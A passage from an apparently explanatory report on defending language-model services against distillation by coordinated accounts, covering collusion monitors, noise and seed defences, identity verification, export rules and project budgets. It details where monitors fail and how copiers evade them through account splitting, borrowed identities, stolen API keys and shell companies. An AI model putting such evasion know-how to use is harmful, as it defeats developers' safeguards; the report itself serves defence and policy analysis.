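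This suggests that hiding can make queries less useful for training, but the evidence is thin. A gain of 4.4 points is about 18 of the 400 test problems, Khilar trained each student only twice, and the answers came from existing data instead of a live model. When the student already had most of the skill, queries that looked natural worked as well as any others. That student, a slightly larger model, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths answers and no more from 900.

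Even an early alarm may come too late. The maths campaign usually set off an alarm in its first week, but by then it had collected enough answers to raise the small student's score by an estimated 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 points that 10,000 answers would have added.

### Where the monitor fails

The colluders made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in each test. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would make up 0.05%. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no detector both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms near the target. Even the roughly 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter would make up 2.5% of a service with a million accounts, and a smaller share of a larger service.

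Khilar tested the effect of scale by combining accounts from different weeks into larger populations, while keeping the same 50 colluders and their 1,640 queries. The thresholds in this table were set with hindsight, so a real developer would do worse.

| Accounts in total | Colluders' share | Campaigns the basic version caught | Campaigns it would have caught if told whom to score |
|---|---|---|---|
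| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The colluders were always unusual enough to exceed the threshold, but in larger populations the monitor picked out the wrong accounts. Scoring up to 20 groups mostly solved this when the thresholds were chosen in hindsight. With thresholds a developer could set in practice, the false-alarm rate was at least 5%.

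The monitor would also flag honest benchmarking. It detects groups of accounts that concentrate on an unusual topic, whatever their purpose, so a customer who runs a maths benchmark from ten accounts looks like a copier in the results above. In the design weeks, it caught the human-written GSM8K questions 94% of the time, compared with 79% for the generated maths problems. Safety researchers and companies comparing models would be among the first people it flagged. A developer would have to ask these customers what they were doing before restricting them, or register large evaluations in advance.

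Relayed requests may be impossible to detect from queries alone. They come from real users, so the α/π limit applies if they follow the same pattern as other users' queries. But a relay might mix several people's conversations in one account or forward only the most valuable requests, and either could make the relay detectable. Khilar did not simulate relays, so this remains an open question.

An operator who understands the monitor can also weaken it, and no version withstood every method Khilar tried.

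The study has one author and uses consumer chats instead of API traffic. IP addresses are a rough substitute for accounts, since people in one office may share an address and one person may use several. The campaigns were also tiny. At 1,640 queries a week, collecting a million answers would take almost 12 years, whereas Alibaba's accounts sent nearly 3 million queries in a day. But Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed. This makes selective reporting less of a worry, although nobody outside the project verified when the predictions were made.

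### Starting from a few known accounts

Content is much more useful once metadata has identified some of the colluders. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and added the 50 accounts whose fingerprints most resembled theirs. This recovered 96 to 100% of all colluders.

The result relies on thresholds chosen in hindsight and on knowing the campaign's size. With 15 of the 50 colluders (30 per cent) already known, only 35 remain to be found, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts must belong to innocent people. That is acceptable for a list that staff will review, but not for automatic bans.

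The monitor can also give staff a starting point for finding colluding accounts. When the basic version raised an alarm in the design weeks, 94 to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12 to 31% of the campaign. Staff could check the flagged accounts' payment and network records for links to the rest.

Khilar also proposes an experiment that produces new timing evidence. The developer slows down a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether other accounts take over the work. Because the weeks are random, ordinary changes in traffic could consistently match the slowdowns only by chance. In simulations where the suspected group contained about half the colluders, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, and campaigns that didn't move it lost 40% of their output.

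But the experiment takes 12 weeks and slows down any honest customers in the group. Honest teams may also have backup accounts that take over automatically, and a simulated team of this kind failed the test 82 to 98% of the time.

### Defences that need no linking

A developer could instead make answers from different accounts less useful when combined. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) does this for encoders, models that convert an image or text into a list of numbers called a vector. Customers use these vectors to train their own small models, for example to sort photographs.

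B4B divides the space of possible vectors into buckets and tracks what fraction f of them each account has reached. Customers with one task usually stay in a small region, while a copier needs to cover most of the space. B4B therefore adds random noise with standard deviation

σ = λ(e^(ln(α/λ) · f/β) − 1),

where α is roughly the noise the developer wants at coverage β, and λ is a small number that keeps the noise low before then. (This α has nothing to do with false alarms.) With α = 5, β = 0.9 and an assumed λ of one millionth, an account that has reached 45% of the buckets gets noise of about 0.002, and one that has reached 90% gets about 5.

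A copier could keep each account's coverage low by using many accounts. To prevent this, B4B also transforms each account's vectors differently, for example by shuffling the order of the numbers. A customer with one account loses nothing, because their own model learns from vectors that are all transformed the same way. A copier with 67 accounts gets 67 incompatible sets and has to convert them to a common form before training a copy on them. Dubiński and colleagues report that this takes extra queries and computation and still results in a worse copy.

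The transformation doesn't carry over to language models, because nobody can use an answer whose words are in random order. The developer could rephrase answers differently for each account, but the meaning would have to stay the same, and a student model can learn from that. Without the transformation, a copier can again keep each account's coverage low by splitting queries across accounts. Coverage is also a poorer signal for text, since a company whose employees use a chatbot for everything may cover as many subjects as a copier does. *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) applies the coverage idea to models of networks such as social graphs, and its defence assumes that each user has an account through which the developer can track them.

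FlowGuard, the system from the PRADA test, evaluates each query by its content and keeps no record of who sent it. It learns what legitimate inputs look like, calculates how probable each new input is, and blocks any whose probability is below a threshold. It caught 96.5% of the queries from one copying method and all of those from the other, whether they came from one client or 100.

Schwarzer and colleagues designed FlowGuard for systems that detect intrusions in energy networks, but they tested it only on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with one run per condition. FlowGuard also blocked 17% of legitimate queries. If 100 of 10,000 queries came from someone copying the model, it would block about 97 of them and 1,683 legitimate ones.

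Both copying methods in the test generate artificial images from noise, and these are easy to tell from real images. Someone copying a language model can send ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues point out that copying methods for text use encyclopedia passages, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions, so a single query often looks harmless. FlowGuard wouldn't need to rely on accounts for text either, but the difference it detects between artificial and real images would mostly be missing from text queries.

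Diao and colleagues' scheme of reusing random seeds across accounts works with text. In the full version, the developer sorts queries into many narrow topics and chooses each seed based on the topic and how many times the account has asked about it. Two accounts that each ask their third question on the same topic share a seed and tend to get similar answers.

They tested this by training three small language models on a large model's answers to maths and coding problems. The students still improved, but only 56 to 81% as much as they did with normal answers. For example, one student's GSM8K score rose by 19.1 points instead of 29.8.

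The test favoured the defence because the copier sent each problem in ten different wordings. A copier who gives each account different problems would lose less, and Diao and colleagues expect the scheme to be weaker against attempts to copy a broad range of a model's abilities. The scheme also affects honest researchers who run the same evaluation from many accounts, since their answers would be less varied than they think. Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers separate access without shared seeds.

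### The privacy cost of a shared query log

To compare accounts by content, a developer has to keep a record of what everyone asks. Khilar's monitor needs embeddings of each account's queries and several weeks of history. Embeddings reveal what a person asked about, even though they aren't the original text. Staff may then read the conversations of flagged accounts, including honest ones. Khilar estimates that on a service with 100,000 accounts, the version that scores up to 20 groups would flag about 160 honest accounts a week.

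A shared log can also leak information to other customers. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied filters that reject suspicious queries. Many of these filters combine queries from different users to guard against Sybil accounts. Whether the filter rejects one user's query then depends on what others have asked, so an attacker can learn about other people's queries by sending carefully chosen ones.

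A filter that blocks questions closely resembling several recent ones from other accounts can reveal what other users are asking. Someone who guesses a question about a confidential merger and gets blocked learns that other people are probably asking about it. Checking each account separately would prevent this, but an operator could then evade the filter by splitting the work across accounts.

How much a detector reveals to attackers depends on how quickly and visibly the developer reacts. If a filter blocks queries immediately, an attacker can see whether each attempt to evade it worked. A weekly alarm that staff review before acting reveals much less, but it also gives someone copying the model more time.

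Defences that don't compare accounts need less data. FlowGuard needs no query history, and Diao and colleagues' scheme needs only a count of each account's queries on each topic. Even those counts show a user's interests, though.

Sharing signals between companies further reduces privacy if the signals include queries, because customers of one company may not expect another to see what they asked. Companies could share only network addresses and details of fraudulent payments. This would expose less about honest customers but omit the content of queries, which helps as evidence when an operator has hidden its payment and network traces.

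## Verifying who is behind an account

A developer can ask customers to prove who they are instead of inferring who runs an account from its payments, timing and queries. Identity verification checks that a real, named person or organisation is behind an account. To enforce a per-identity cap, the developer also has to know whether the same customer has already verified another account. Douceur's trusted authority establishes both, but many commercial checks establish only the first.

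### Four levels of checks

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open | Does it stop one person from verifying many accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number or payment card | Someone can receive a text or make a payment | Who that person is | No, because anyone can get more numbers and cards |
| Identity document with a live photo | Someone who looks like the photo on a valid document took part in the check | Who uses the account afterwards, and for whom | Only if the developer recognises people it has already verified |
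| Registered organisation | An official register lists the organisation, and the applicant may act for it | Who owns it, and whether it does any real business | No, because one person can register several companies |
| Owners who control the organisation | Which people or parent company stand behind it | What they do with the answers, and whether they act for someone else | Largely, if the owners are truthful and the developer counts their companies together |

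In a document check, software compares the face on the document with the face in front of the camera, and the same person can pass any number of times. To detect repeat customers, the developer has to compare each new customer with everyone it has already verified. Comparing document numbers isn't enough, because one person may lawfully hold a passport, a driving licence and a residence permit.

Comparing faces works only if the software makes very few false matches. If it wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million stored faces would match an honest new customer with ten strangers on average. Requiring the same birth date as well would remove nearly all of these false matches, but the developer or a contractor would have to store the faces and birth dates of millions of people.

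Ownership checks can also miss firms under common control. If a parent company owns 60% of one firm, which owns 60% of another, the parent's indirect stake in the second firm is 36%, yet the parent controls both. A rule that multiplies the stakes and ignores anything below 50% would treat the second firm as independent. The developer also relies on what owners declare and on company registers, which publish different information in different countries.

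### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic began asking some consumer accounts for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026). Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks on individuals and, by the end of August, on organisations too. An organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number, and its representative has to show an ID.

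Most Anthropic customers don't have to verify their identity. Anthropic may ask them to when they want to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. Its September report adds that signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, can trigger a check, and that Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban after verification.

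These triggers keep most honest customers out of the process, but an operator whose accounts show no signs of resale or of an unsupported location may never have to verify any of them either. Anthropic's help page also mentions no limit on how many accounts one person may verify, although Anthropic may enforce an unpublished one.

When OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in April 2025, each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). By August 2026, the rule in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* was stricter. An individual can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead OpenAI to block access.

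An operator whose accounts each last ten days before being banned would need 37 accounts to keep one running for a year. Under the 90-day rule, nine people could supply them by taking turns, provided OpenAI let them verify again after a ban, while the newer rule would require 37 people.

But OpenAI uses verification mainly to decide who gets additional products, models and features. Customers who don't pass keep their existing access. Someone who wants to copy a model that OpenAI offers without verification can therefore ignore the check, and the one-person rule doesn't limit them. Anthropic's rule is harsher on the accounts it applies to, because customers who fail the check lose their account.

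OpenAI may also verify businesses. It can compare an organisation's details with official business or tax records, examine documents and ask about the intended use. This is better evidence than a name on a sign-up form. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention tracing a company's owners, though the "compliance or risk screening" it mentions could include that.

### Wider access for verified users

Some programmes offer verified people access that ordinary customers can't get. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives security researchers models that refuse fewer of their requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The expansion coincided with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model variant for defensive security work.

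These programmes verify people mainly to control what they can ask. A hospital's security team and a criminal may send the same question about a software flaw, and the developer wants to answer only the hospital's team. Anthropic makes a similar argument about biology in its September report, concluding that classifiers, which judge a request by its content, can't reliably identify intent in highly technical work. It also concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

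A verified account with special access is valuable to thieves, so OpenAI also protects the login. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026), individual members of the cyber programme have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026. This is a cryptographic key that stays on a physical device. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access.

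The passkey makes it harder to steal an account or hand the login to a stranger, but the real member can still sign in and send someone else's questions. If the developer also gives verified members a higher query cap, a copier gains more by borrowing one of their accounts.

### What verification does to each route

Verification works best against Sybil accounts. In the earlier example, an operator who got 1,000 queries from each account before losing it needed 16,000 accounts for 16 million queries. Under a strict rule of one account per person, the operator needs 16,000 different people, each either willing to show their documents and face or the victim of identity theft, which is much harder than buying 16,000 phone checks.

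The cost depends on what people charge to lend an identity. At an assumed $200 each, identities add 20 cents to the cost of each query, as in the earlier table. A student might accept less, especially if the only penalty is losing access to a service they don't use. But under a one-person rule, anyone who lends their identity can't verify an account of their own later.

Verification can also slow the replacement of banned accounts. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the campaigns it disclosed in February, others took their place within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Let v be the number of new verified accounts an operator can obtain per day. Over a long campaign, the operator can send on average at most

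v × c × L

queries a day, where cL is again the number of queries one account yields. If each account yields 1,000 queries and the operator finds 50 new people a day, that comes to 50,000 queries a day. A million queries take 20 days, and 16 million take 320. To sustain Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million queries a day, the operator would have to find almost 3,000 new people every day. Verifying accounts in advance allows a faster burst, but the operator still has to spend the same 320 days finding 16,000 people.

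This estimate assumes that verified accounts don't last longer than others, but staff might hesitate to ban someone who has shown a passport. If they take 30 days to ban an account instead of 10, each account yields three times as many queries and the operator needs a third as many people.

Verification is less useful against resellers because it can reveal who holds the account, but not who the reseller's customers are. If the operator of Poison Claude had verified an account with a genuine passport, the developer would have learned one name but not the identities of the service's 881 users. The developer could still use that name to refuse the person a new account after a ban, and a court or regulator may be able to act against them. But the reseller could then pay someone else to verify the next account.

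Verification does nothing about pooling, since a programme for vetted researchers already knows who they are.

### Borrowed identities and stolen keys

A live photo shows that the right person was present during the check, but not who uses the account the next day. If the owner of the document cooperates with a copier, the person exists, the document is valid and the face matches, so better forgery detection wouldn't help. The developer could repeat the check from time to time so that lending an identity requires continued cooperation.

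Sometimes the account's owner doesn't know about the extra use. Anthropic says proxy services often use stolen API keys that belong to legitimate companies or individuals. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who has it can usually send requests as the customer. In a separate hacking case in the September report, an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks.

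When someone uses a stolen key, verification records identify the victim, which can help the developer warn them. But a strict identity check on the victim's account may make the thief's queries look more trustworthy. A cap would limit what the thief obtains through one key, and an owner who watches the bill may notice the extra queries.

### Shell companies and lawful subsidiaries

A shell company can be validly registered and still hide who receives the answers. The company through which MiniMax allegedly ran its proxy service had no obvious links to MiniMax, so it might have passed a check of its legal name and registration number. Finding the connection would have required checking who controlled the company, perhaps using evidence that its owners didn't volunteer.

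Companies can create new legal entities quickly. Just Security cites findings by Kharon, a risk intelligence company, that Chinese technology companies on US restriction lists set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department wrote a rule extending the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by companies on the lists, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

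However, subsidiaries can buy AI services openly. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms with alleged links to China's military. OpenAI and Google confirmed the sales, which were legal because US export controls did not generally stop Chinese-owned companies from buying AI services in Singapore.

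The three developers follow different rules:

- OpenAI blocks access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards. It told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", as The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* reports.
- Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids customers to distil its models.
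- Anthropic bans both Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that OpenAI suspended API access in June for users affiliated with Alibaba. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* says OpenAI suspected distillation. Such a suspension depends on knowing which customers belong to Alibaba, whether they disclosed this or OpenAI worked it out itself.

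A company can also exceed the cap through its subsidiaries. If it has 20 and each may collect 15,000 answers a month, the group can collect 300,000. A developer that knows who owns the subsidiaries can count their queries together under one cap. This would be hard on a large conglomerate whose businesses are largely unrelated, so the developer might reasonably give it a higher cap than a small firm.

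A ban on all Chinese-owned subsidiaries is simpler to state, but it gives them a reason to conceal their ownership. Anthropic's ban did not prevent the largest distillation campaign it had measured, which it attributed to Alibaba. Open sales in Singapore might not have prevented that campaign either, because a company that wants to distil a model has reason to avoid using an account in its own name under either policy. But open sales let a subsidiary with an ordinary need for AI buy access without hiding who owns it.

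### Laws that require companies to know their customers

"Know your customer" rules have long required banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed extending the idea to computing by requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024) explains that the providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers.

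That proposal would have done little about model copying. It covered services on which customers run software they choose, so it probably would not have covered a developer that only sells answers from its own model. It also defined a foreign reseller as one with a formal business relationship with the provider, so it excluded proxy services that resell access without permission.

In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule classifies direct customers by their ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.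 The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for such companies.

Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are. If a data centre refuses to say, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding the question. The rule creates a stronger incentive to identify customers than AI companies' help pages do. However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier treated the provision of computing power as outside its export rules and had supported a bill to change that, so the rule's legal basis may be open to challenge.

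The rule's threshold is also based on computing power. Someone who copies a model by collecting a million of its answers through many small accounts may never rent a chip or come near that threshold.

The US government came closest to requiring identity checks for access to a model itself in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions.

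The episode shows how little a developer may know about the people who use its models. Even if Anthropic had verified every account holder, a company account would have covered employees of many nationalities. To comply without shutting down, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each user, including those its business customers served.

Congress has also considered penalties. Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the BLADE Act in August 2026 to deter large-scale distillation by foreign adversaries, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). Just Security argues for sanctions against the laboratories, the individuals involved and proxy service operators, because bans alone do them little harm. Identity checks complement sanctions because the government has to know whom to punish. None of the measures described here requires an AI developer to identify everyone who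 buys ordinary access to its models.

### What limits on cold medicine achieved

The United States already uses per-person limits with identity checks for pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people can use to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Shops must keep the medicine out of customers' reach, check photo identification and record each sale.

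The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence in January 2013. Police reported fewer methamphetamine laboratories after the states and the federal government restricted sales, but the number began to rise again after 2007. The GAO attributed the rise mainly to a simpler production method and to "smurfing", in which several people each buy a permitted amount and give it to one producer.

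Ten people who each buy 9 grams can supply 90 grams in 30 days. They can use their real names, and the shops do nothing wrong by serving them.

Many states connected the shops' records electronically so that someone who had reached the limit at one pharmacy couldn't buy more at another. The GAO found that these systems helped enforce the limit on each buyer and gave the police useful leads, but had not reduced the number of laboratories. Shared records don't prevent a group of people from each buying up to the limit.

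Oregon (from 2006) and Mississippi (from 2010) went further and required a prescription. Reported laboratories declined in both states, and the GAO concluded that the requirement appeared to have contributed. Oregon's numbers had already fallen sharply before the change, so the requirement can't explain the whole decline. The effect on patients was unclear.

The electronic records are the closest equivalent to AI developers strictly verifying identities and applying one limit across hosts. A prescription also requires a doctor to decide whether the person needs the medicine. A developer could similarly ask a reviewer to approve the purpose of a large number of queries. Group buyers would then need a plausible reason for each purchase as well as another identity.

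The comparison is imperfect, and some of the differences make matters worse for AI developers. A drug producer uses up the medicine and has to send people to buy more, but any number of copiers can use the same answers and resell them. Police can seize the supplies in a laboratory they find, but nobody can reliably recall a data set that has spread to several countries. Pharmacies also deal with customers in person under one country's laws, whereas an AI developer's customers may be anywhere.

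A handful of friends can buy the few boxes of medicine a small laboratory needs, but the copier in the earlier example needs 67 people to collect a million answers. This difference helps the developer, because a larger group is harder to recruit and more of its members might expose the scheme. We also lack comparable outcome data for AI, because police can count the laboratories they find but nobody has a reliable count of copied models.

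### What verification costs honest users

Some legitimate users can't pass an identity check. Anthropic and OpenAI refuse digital IDs, mobile driving licences and temporary paper documents. OpenAI accepts IDs only from the countries and territories it supports, while Anthropic accepts them from most countries. Someone whose licence has expired, or who is waiting for a replacement passport, may have to go without the service for weeks.

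Suppose a service has a million accounts, and a Sybil operator controls 25,000 of them. If the developer verifies everyone, 975,000 honest customers have to show a document. If 1% of them can't, 9,750 lose their accounts under a rule like Anthropic's. If the developer instead checks only suspicious accounts, and nine in ten of those belong to the operator, it can check all 25,000 Sybil accounts while asking fewer than 2,800 honest customers for a document. But the developer would need a good way to find the Sybil accounts, and Khilar's experiments on detecting coordinated accounts suggest that this is difficult on a large service.

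Storing identity documents creates another risk. The company Persona collects and holds the IDs and selfies for Anthropic, which can view the records when needed, such as to decide an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or use them to train models. This arrangement keeps the documents separate from people's conversations, but it makes Persona's records a target for thieves. Gadget Review notes that Persona also collects templates of facial geometry, which count as biometric data. A customer whose template is stolen can't change their face the way they could replace a password or passport.

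A legal duty to identify customers could require companies to keep even more customer data. When the Commerce Department proposed its rule for cloud providers in 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) objected that providers would have to collect documents from American customers too, to establish that those customers weren't foreign. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* also criticises how long providers would have to store foreign customers' addresses, payment details and records of each time they used their accounts.

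The libertarian Cato Institute doubts that such duties would do more good than harm. Its paper *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that governments should first try harsher penalties, better enforcement and better security practices. It gives the example of a company that must tell an AI laboratory how many accounts it wants and what share of them it will use for security tasks. The company might avoid security work altogether to escape the scrutiny, leaving fewer people working on defence.

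Cato accepts that identity checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems. That distinction also makes sense for model copying, because it is reasonable to expect a few hundred organisations testing an unreleased model to identify themselves, and the developer has more to lose if one of them copies it. But most copying to date has targeted models on general sale, where identity checks would affect millions of people.

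Researchers who test whether a model gives dangerous advice may want to stay anonymous so that the developer doesn't learn about the study before it is published. The developer could close the account, or quietly give the researcher more careful answers than other customers get. Even if no developer would do this, readers have more reason to trust a test when the developer couldn't recognise the tester. Researchers in vetted programmes give up this anonymity in return for better access. Independent researchers would lose it too if every account had to be verified.

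### Proving that someone is one person without naming them

A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets someone prove they are a real and distinct person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). Their proposal requires an issuer to give each person at most one credential. It also requires that nobody can use the credential to trace a person's activity from one service to another, even if the services and the issuer share their records.

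One way to build such a system works as follows:

1. An issuer, which could be a government office, checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials.
2. The applicant's device creates a secret number s, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When the person signs up with an AI developer, the device calculates a pseudonym, P = F(s, d), where d is the developer's name and F is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards.
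4. The device sends P along with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows P comes from a secret the issuer has signed without revealing the secret or the signature.
5. The developer counts queries against P.

A person always has the same pseudonym with a given developer, so opening a second account doesn't give them a second allowance. They have a different pseudonym with each developer, so two companies can't tell that they share a customer. A developer could therefore cap queries per person without collecting passports and face images. The issuer still has to check people's identities, but it doesn't learn which services they use.

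The choice of pseudonym also determines what kind of cap is possible. If the device includes the month in the calculation, P changes every month, so the developer can enforce a monthly cap without connecting a person's March queries to their April ones. A lifetime budget requires a permanent pseudonym, which lets the developer build up a long record of the holder's questions. Those questions may eventually reveal who the person is, despite the mathematical guarantees.

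A system that relies on credentials also needs a rule for who may issue them. If a developer accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare their records, one person may be able to get five. The copier who needs 67 identities could then get them with only 14 people. A single issuer avoids this problem, but everyone has to trust it, and anyone it rejects can't get a credential elsewhere.

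People can lend or sell their credentials. Tying a credential's secret key to a device makes this less convenient, but the owner can still forward someone else's queries. Because the developer doesn't know the owner's name, it can do little more than ban the pseudonym. If the issuer won't provide another credential, the ban stops the owner from returning to that developer under a new pseudonym.

People can still collude even if every credential works perfectly. Sixty-seven people who collude have 67 valid pseudonyms and 67 allowances. A company that asks each of its 5,000 employees to collect 15,000 answers could obtain 75 million. An ordinary identity check might have shown that they share an employer, but a personhood credential hides that along with their names.

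## Budgets set for a project, an institution or the whole programme

Sixty-seven colluding researchers can collect a million answers because each has a separate allowance. A programme can prevent this by giving each approved project a single allowance, which everyone working on it shares.

### How a project budget works

A project budget for research on a closed AI model could work like this:

1. The lead researcher describes the study and estimates how many answers it needs. A reviewer approves the purpose and sets an allowance, say 60,000 answers for the whole study.
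2. The lead researcher names the other members, and the programme checks each of them before giving them access.
3. Every member's queries count against the one allowance.
4. The programme keeps a ledger of the answers it has released to the project, with the date and the member who asked.
5. If the team runs out, the lead researcher can ask for more, explaining what the team did with the first 60,000 answers and why it needs the rest.

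Platforms that share data with outsiders already use several of these steps. According to TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its research tools, the lead researcher of an approved project can add up to nine collaborators once TikTok has reviewed them. The whole team shares one quota, so a team of ten gets no more data than a single researcher. YouTube has a strict version of the last step. An app developer who wants more quota must pass a compliance audit, use the extra quota only for the approved purpose, and apply again if the purpose changes.

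*But Can You Use It?* (2024), a paper on systems that protect privacy by adding noise to statistics, also proposes a budget for each research proposal instead of a fixed budget for each user. Researchers already have to justify their requests for restricted data, so the procedure would be familiar. The main concern in the paper is fairness, because some researchers would get larger budgets than others.

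When several people share a budget, the ledger has to count runs in progress as well as finished ones. Suppose a team has 10,000 answers left and two members each start a run of 8,000. A ledger that counts only finished runs will let both go ahead, and the team will exceed its allowance by 6,000. Meta's *Rate limiting and query budgeting* describes how the company avoids this in its Content Library, a research tool for searching posts on Facebook and Instagram. When a researcher starts a long search, Meta reserves part of their budget for the expected results. Researchers can also estimate the size of a search beforehand and check how much of their budget is left. At LinkedIn, Rogers and colleagues deduct an analyst's queries at every data centre from the same budget, but the data centres' records agree only after a delay, so an analyst could in principle overspend slightly in the meantime.

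All entries in the ledger also need a common unit. *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021), which tests methods for letting researchers analyse confidential tax data, uses the same privacy parameters for every method so that the losses can be added up. For a language model, the number of answers is a crude unit, because a one-word answer and a 10,000-token solution each count as one, although a student model learns far more from the solution. Counting tokens would probably be better, but the examples below count answers to keep the arithmetic simple.

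### Forty researchers or eight projects

Suppose a developer decides that 500,000 answers in one place would be dangerous, and allows 40 researchers 50,000 answers each. Together they can collect 2,000,000 answers, four times the danger level, and any 11 of them can exceed that level by pooling their answers.

Now suppose the same 40 people form eight teams of five, and each team's project has a budget of 60,000 answers. The eight projects can get at most 480,000 answers in total, which is below the danger level even if everyone colludes. Adding members to a team doesn't increase its budget.

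Teams do get fewer answers under a project budget, since five researchers with 50,000 each could previously have pooled 250,000 for a joint study. But if the developer had instead cut individual allowances to stay below the danger level, each person would have had about 12,000. Two researchers would then have had 24,000 between them and a good reason to recruit colleagues they didn't need. With a project budget, the reviewer can give a pair 60,000 if the study requires it. A study with 24,000 answers has a 9% chance of missing a harmful behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, while one with 60,000 has a 0.25% chance.

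The total of 480,000 depends on there being only eight projects. If every team splits its study in two and gets approval for both halves, 16 projects can collect 960,000 answers, almost twice the danger level.

The same problem arises whether the cap applies to logins, people, projects or universities. If each unit may receive c answers and a group can obtain m units, the group can collect mc answers. Some units are harder to obtain than others. A phone check for another account costs about 26 cents in the US, whereas another project at TikTok requires a research proposal, evidence of ethical review, disclosure of funding and typically a wait of up to four weeks, according to TikTok's *Research Tools*. Project budgets are therefore much stronger than account caps, but only a limit on the total across all units holds however many units a group obtains.

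### Ways to get a second allowance

Researchers can split a study without deceiving anyone. A team that wants to know how often a model gives dangerous medical advice might reasonably apply to study its answers in English first and submit a separate application for Spanish. A reviewer who sees both applications has to decide whether they are one project or two.

YouTube's rule for this bans "sharding", creating several projects to get more quota for a single service or use case. YouTube defines a use case as "a consistent set of analyses, features, or actions performed via a service". But it allows separate projects for a company's iPhone app, Android app and internal analytics, so a company with all three can have three quotas. By the same logic, the English and Spanish studies could each have a budget. A research programme would do better to count the two applications together if the same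 people will end up with both sets of answers.

Teams can also run one study after another. If all eight teams finish their first study and get another 60,000 answers each for a second, the total again reaches 960,000. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes a programme where this can happen. OpenAI won't top up a grant of up to $1,000, but a researcher who needs more can submit a new application describing their progress. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, so someone who won the full grant each time would receive $4,000 a year, or 40,000 answers at ten cents each. Reviewers could use the progress description to count the answers the team already has, if the programme tells them to.

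Joint research across institutions raises a similar problem. TikTok requires a separate application from each organisation, even when they are working together. If each application brings its own quota, a study at three universities gets three quotas. Separate applications make sense when each institution must take responsibility for its own staff and data security, but to guard against copying, a programme would need to put all three under one budget.

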